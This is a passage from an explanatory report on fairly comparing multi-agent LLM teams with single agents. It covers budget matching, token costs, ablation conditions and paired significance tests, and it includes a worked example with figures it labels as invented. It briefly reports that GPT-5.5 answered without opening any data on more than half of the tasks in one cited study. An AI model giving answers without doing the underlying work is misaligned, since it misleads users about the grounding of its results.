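In the cost-matched test in *SwarmBench*, the team beat the single agent on long documents, long reports and wide web searches, but not on tracing software failures to their cause. The team's workers could run on any of six models, however, while the single agent always ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the benefit of mixing models may be large. In a separate comparison on the web searches, GPT-5-mini alone scored 6.32, a vote among the six models scored 26.66, and a team with GPT-5.4 as its builder scored 38.67. The vote, which used no builder, therefore closed about 63% of the gap between GPT-5-mini and the team.

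Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested a team closer to the one this report describes, with a planner that has no tools, specialists that do, and a reviewer that accepts each result or sends it back. The agents answered questions that combine files, databases, documents and web pages. The team gave GPT-5.5 its largest gains, using 4 to 16 times as many calls as the single agent. To find out whether the extra calls explained the gains, Sourati and colleagues ran two more versions of the single agent. In one, a program rejected the agent's final answer until it had taken at least one action. In the other, the program rejected the answer until the agent had used as many calls as the team. The figures are percentages.

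| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, at least one action | One agent, the team's number of calls | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 22 | 40 | 38 | 73 |
| HybridDeepResearch | 8 | 22 | 25 | 53 |
| FDABench, multiple choice | 3 | 6 | 6 | 40 |

The extra calls closed between 7% and 37% of the gap, so computation alone doesn't explain this team's success. But the single agent wasted its budget, typically running one action and then repeating its answer after every rejection until the calls ran out. It also cost only 33% to 62% as much as the team, so the budgets were equal in calls but not in money. In this study, GPT-5.5 had an unusual habit of answering without opening any data, which it did on more than half of all the tasks. The planner corrected this by demanding evidence, but requiring a single agent to attach evidence to each answer might have corrected some of it too.

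In the same study, the stronger agents (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) usually opened the data without prompting. Using a team lowered their scores by an average of 5 points and cost 1.7 times as much as using a single agent. This result is clearer because the single agents scored higher and spent less, so no budget matching is needed. The reviewer approved 87% of these teams' wrong answers.

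A third test varied the budget. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* compared a team, made up of a builder and its workers, with one agent at writing computer-checked proofs about programs. The two solved about as many problems at small budgets, but at the largest budget the single agent running GPT-5.4 solved more on every set of problems. On the hardest set, the team led up to about 120,000 tokens per problem, after which the single agent overtook it. The paper attributes this to the builder's decisions, each of which can interrupt work that needed more attempts. A comparison at only one budget could therefore have favoured either the team or the single agent.

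The team's design also matters. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that design teams automatically. A vote over five runs of one model usually matched or beat them, although some of the systems cost ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then wrote 588 questions that suit a team, in which several investors trade shares and the solver must work out who reaches a target profit first. The automatic teams still scored lower than the vote. A team they designed by hand, with a separate chain of agents for each investor and an ordinary program to compare the results, outperformed both the vote and the automatic teams, except with GPT-4o.

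A team can also save time. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh and Salakhutdinov, 2026), a manager split desktop and web tasks into a dependency graph. The team beat single agents by 3.4% to 25.5% and finished one set of long web tasks about 1.5 times as fast. A team that is no more accurate than one agent may still be worth its cost if the user needs an answer quickly.

### Setting the single agent's budget

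For a debate, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate answers, k, that use the same number of tokens:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts every agent's answer in every round. The second counts the reading, since each agent reads the others' K − 1 latest answers in every round after the first.

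With four agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the formula gives 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 14, so a fair test compares this debate with a vote over 14 single answers, not four.

Matching the debate and single answers by money gives a different number of single answers, because reading a token costs less than writing one. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing, it costs 4.8 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The debate's eight answers cost 38.4 cents, and the twelve messages its agents read add 9.6 cents. The total is 48 cents, the cost of ten single answers.

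The formula doesn't fit a hierarchical team, whose workers take many steps and usually don't read one another's messages. The evaluator has to add up the tokens in the log instead, including those used for the builder's decisions, recruiting, every worker's steps, reviews, retries and crashed runs. Counting calls is not enough, because an agent rereads its history at each step, so later calls tend to use more tokens.

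Suppose a worker starts with 3,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 to its history. Over ten steps it reads 10 × 3,000 + 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 120,000 tokens, so three such workers read 360,000. One agent that takes all 30 steps reads 960,000. Both approaches make 30 calls, but the single agent reads 2.7 times as many tokens. If text stored from earlier steps is billed at $0.20 per million tokens, reading costs about $0.67 for the single agent and $0.56 for the workers. Money is usually the most practical thing to match, since it is what the organisation pays, but the report should also give tokens and time.

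*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* describes a sensible way to match a single agent's usage to the team's. It measures the team's usage per case, then uses a separate set of development cases to adjust the single agent's limit until its usage is within 10% of the team's. The researchers chose which team to match before looking at the main results, and they report how much the team and the single agent each used on the test cases.

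The single agent also needs a good way to use its budget. It can work longer in one run or make several attempts. When the answers are short, a program can pick the most common one. For reports, one more model call can choose or combine the attempts. The evaluator should try these options on the development cases and keep the one that works best. If the team's reviewer can run tests, the single agent should be able to run them too.

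### Five conditions

Suppose the council has collected 100 more finished supplier reports with known answers. It can't reuse the 40 earlier cases, because it revised the team to fix the mistakes the team made on them. It runs five conditions on the new cases, all with the same model, tools and scoring. The results are invented.

| Condition | Set-up | Right, of 100 | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
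| One agent | One ordinary run | 35 | €0.90 |
| One agent with the team's budget | Three runs, then a call that combines them | 52 | €3.50 |
| Team without a reviewer | The workers may spend the money saved | 55 | €3.50 |
| Team with fixed members | The builder still plans, gives briefs and orders retries, but can't change the members | 58 | €3.50 |
| Full team | Everything | 59 | €3.50 |

The full team solves 24 more cases than one ordinary run. More computation accounts for 17 of them and coordination for seven. The reviewer seems to add four cases and changing the members seems to add one.

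Each of the two reduced teams lacks only the part under test, whereas the static version of Captain Agent also lost its builder's planning. The third condition removes the reviewer much as TeamBench did. Removing a reviewer also changes the budget, which may be part of why the reviewer looks useful or harmful.

The council should name its main comparison in advance, which here is the full team against the single agent with the same budget. Trying many designs and reporting the best can produce false gains. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 team layouts, none of which had a real advantage, and the naive procedure certified a gain 24.6% of the time. A nested procedure, which keeps the choice of layout separate from the final test, reduced this to 2.0%.

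### A paired test

All five conditions use the same cases, so the council can compare them case by case. In the main comparison, the full team and the single agent solve the same 47 cases and fail the same 36, so these 83 cases don't show which is better. Of the other 17, the team solves 12 and the single agent solves 5.

If neither were better, each of those 17 cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 17 tosses is 9,402 / 131,072, or 0.072. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.14. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the gain is unproved. A split of 13 to 4 would have fallen just below the threshold.

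The team's gain could still be real, even though it is unproved. The 95% interval runs from about one case fewer for the team to 15 more. If the same pattern continued over 200 cases, the split would be 24 to 10 in the team's favour and p would be about 0.02. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a sequential team on 1,175 questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The same test gives p < 0.001 for that difference.

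The number of cases that the council needs depends on the gain g and on d, the share of cases that only one side solves. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, it needs about

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

With g = 0.07 and d = 0.17, n is about 270. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, calculated how many tasks are needed on a customer-service benchmark where the two sides disagreed more often, in 32% of tasks. Detecting a gain of 20 points takes 61 tasks, a gain of 10 points takes 249, and a gain of 5 points takes 1,003.

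They also showed that one run can be misleading. They compared versions of a system before its coordination feature had anything to do, so the versions should have performed alike. On 100 tasks, one version solved 10 more than another, but in a repeat the difference was zero. Another pair differed by a statistically significant 18 points (p = 0.012) in the first run and by −3 in the repeat. The council should therefore run every condition more than once and average the results for each case before comparing conditions. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on each case, but they aren't a substitute for testing more cases.

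Meanwhile, the council can decide by comparing costs. Raising the single agent's budget costs €260 more per hundred reports but saves €425, because officials redo 17 fewer reports at €25 each. Replacing that agent with the full team costs nothing extra per report and may save officials from redoing another seven, worth €175, but the interval runs from a loss of €25 to a saving of about €375. The team also needs somebody to maintain its briefs and read its logs. If that work costs more than €175 per hundred reports, the council should keep the single agent with the larger budget, even if the seven-case gain is real.
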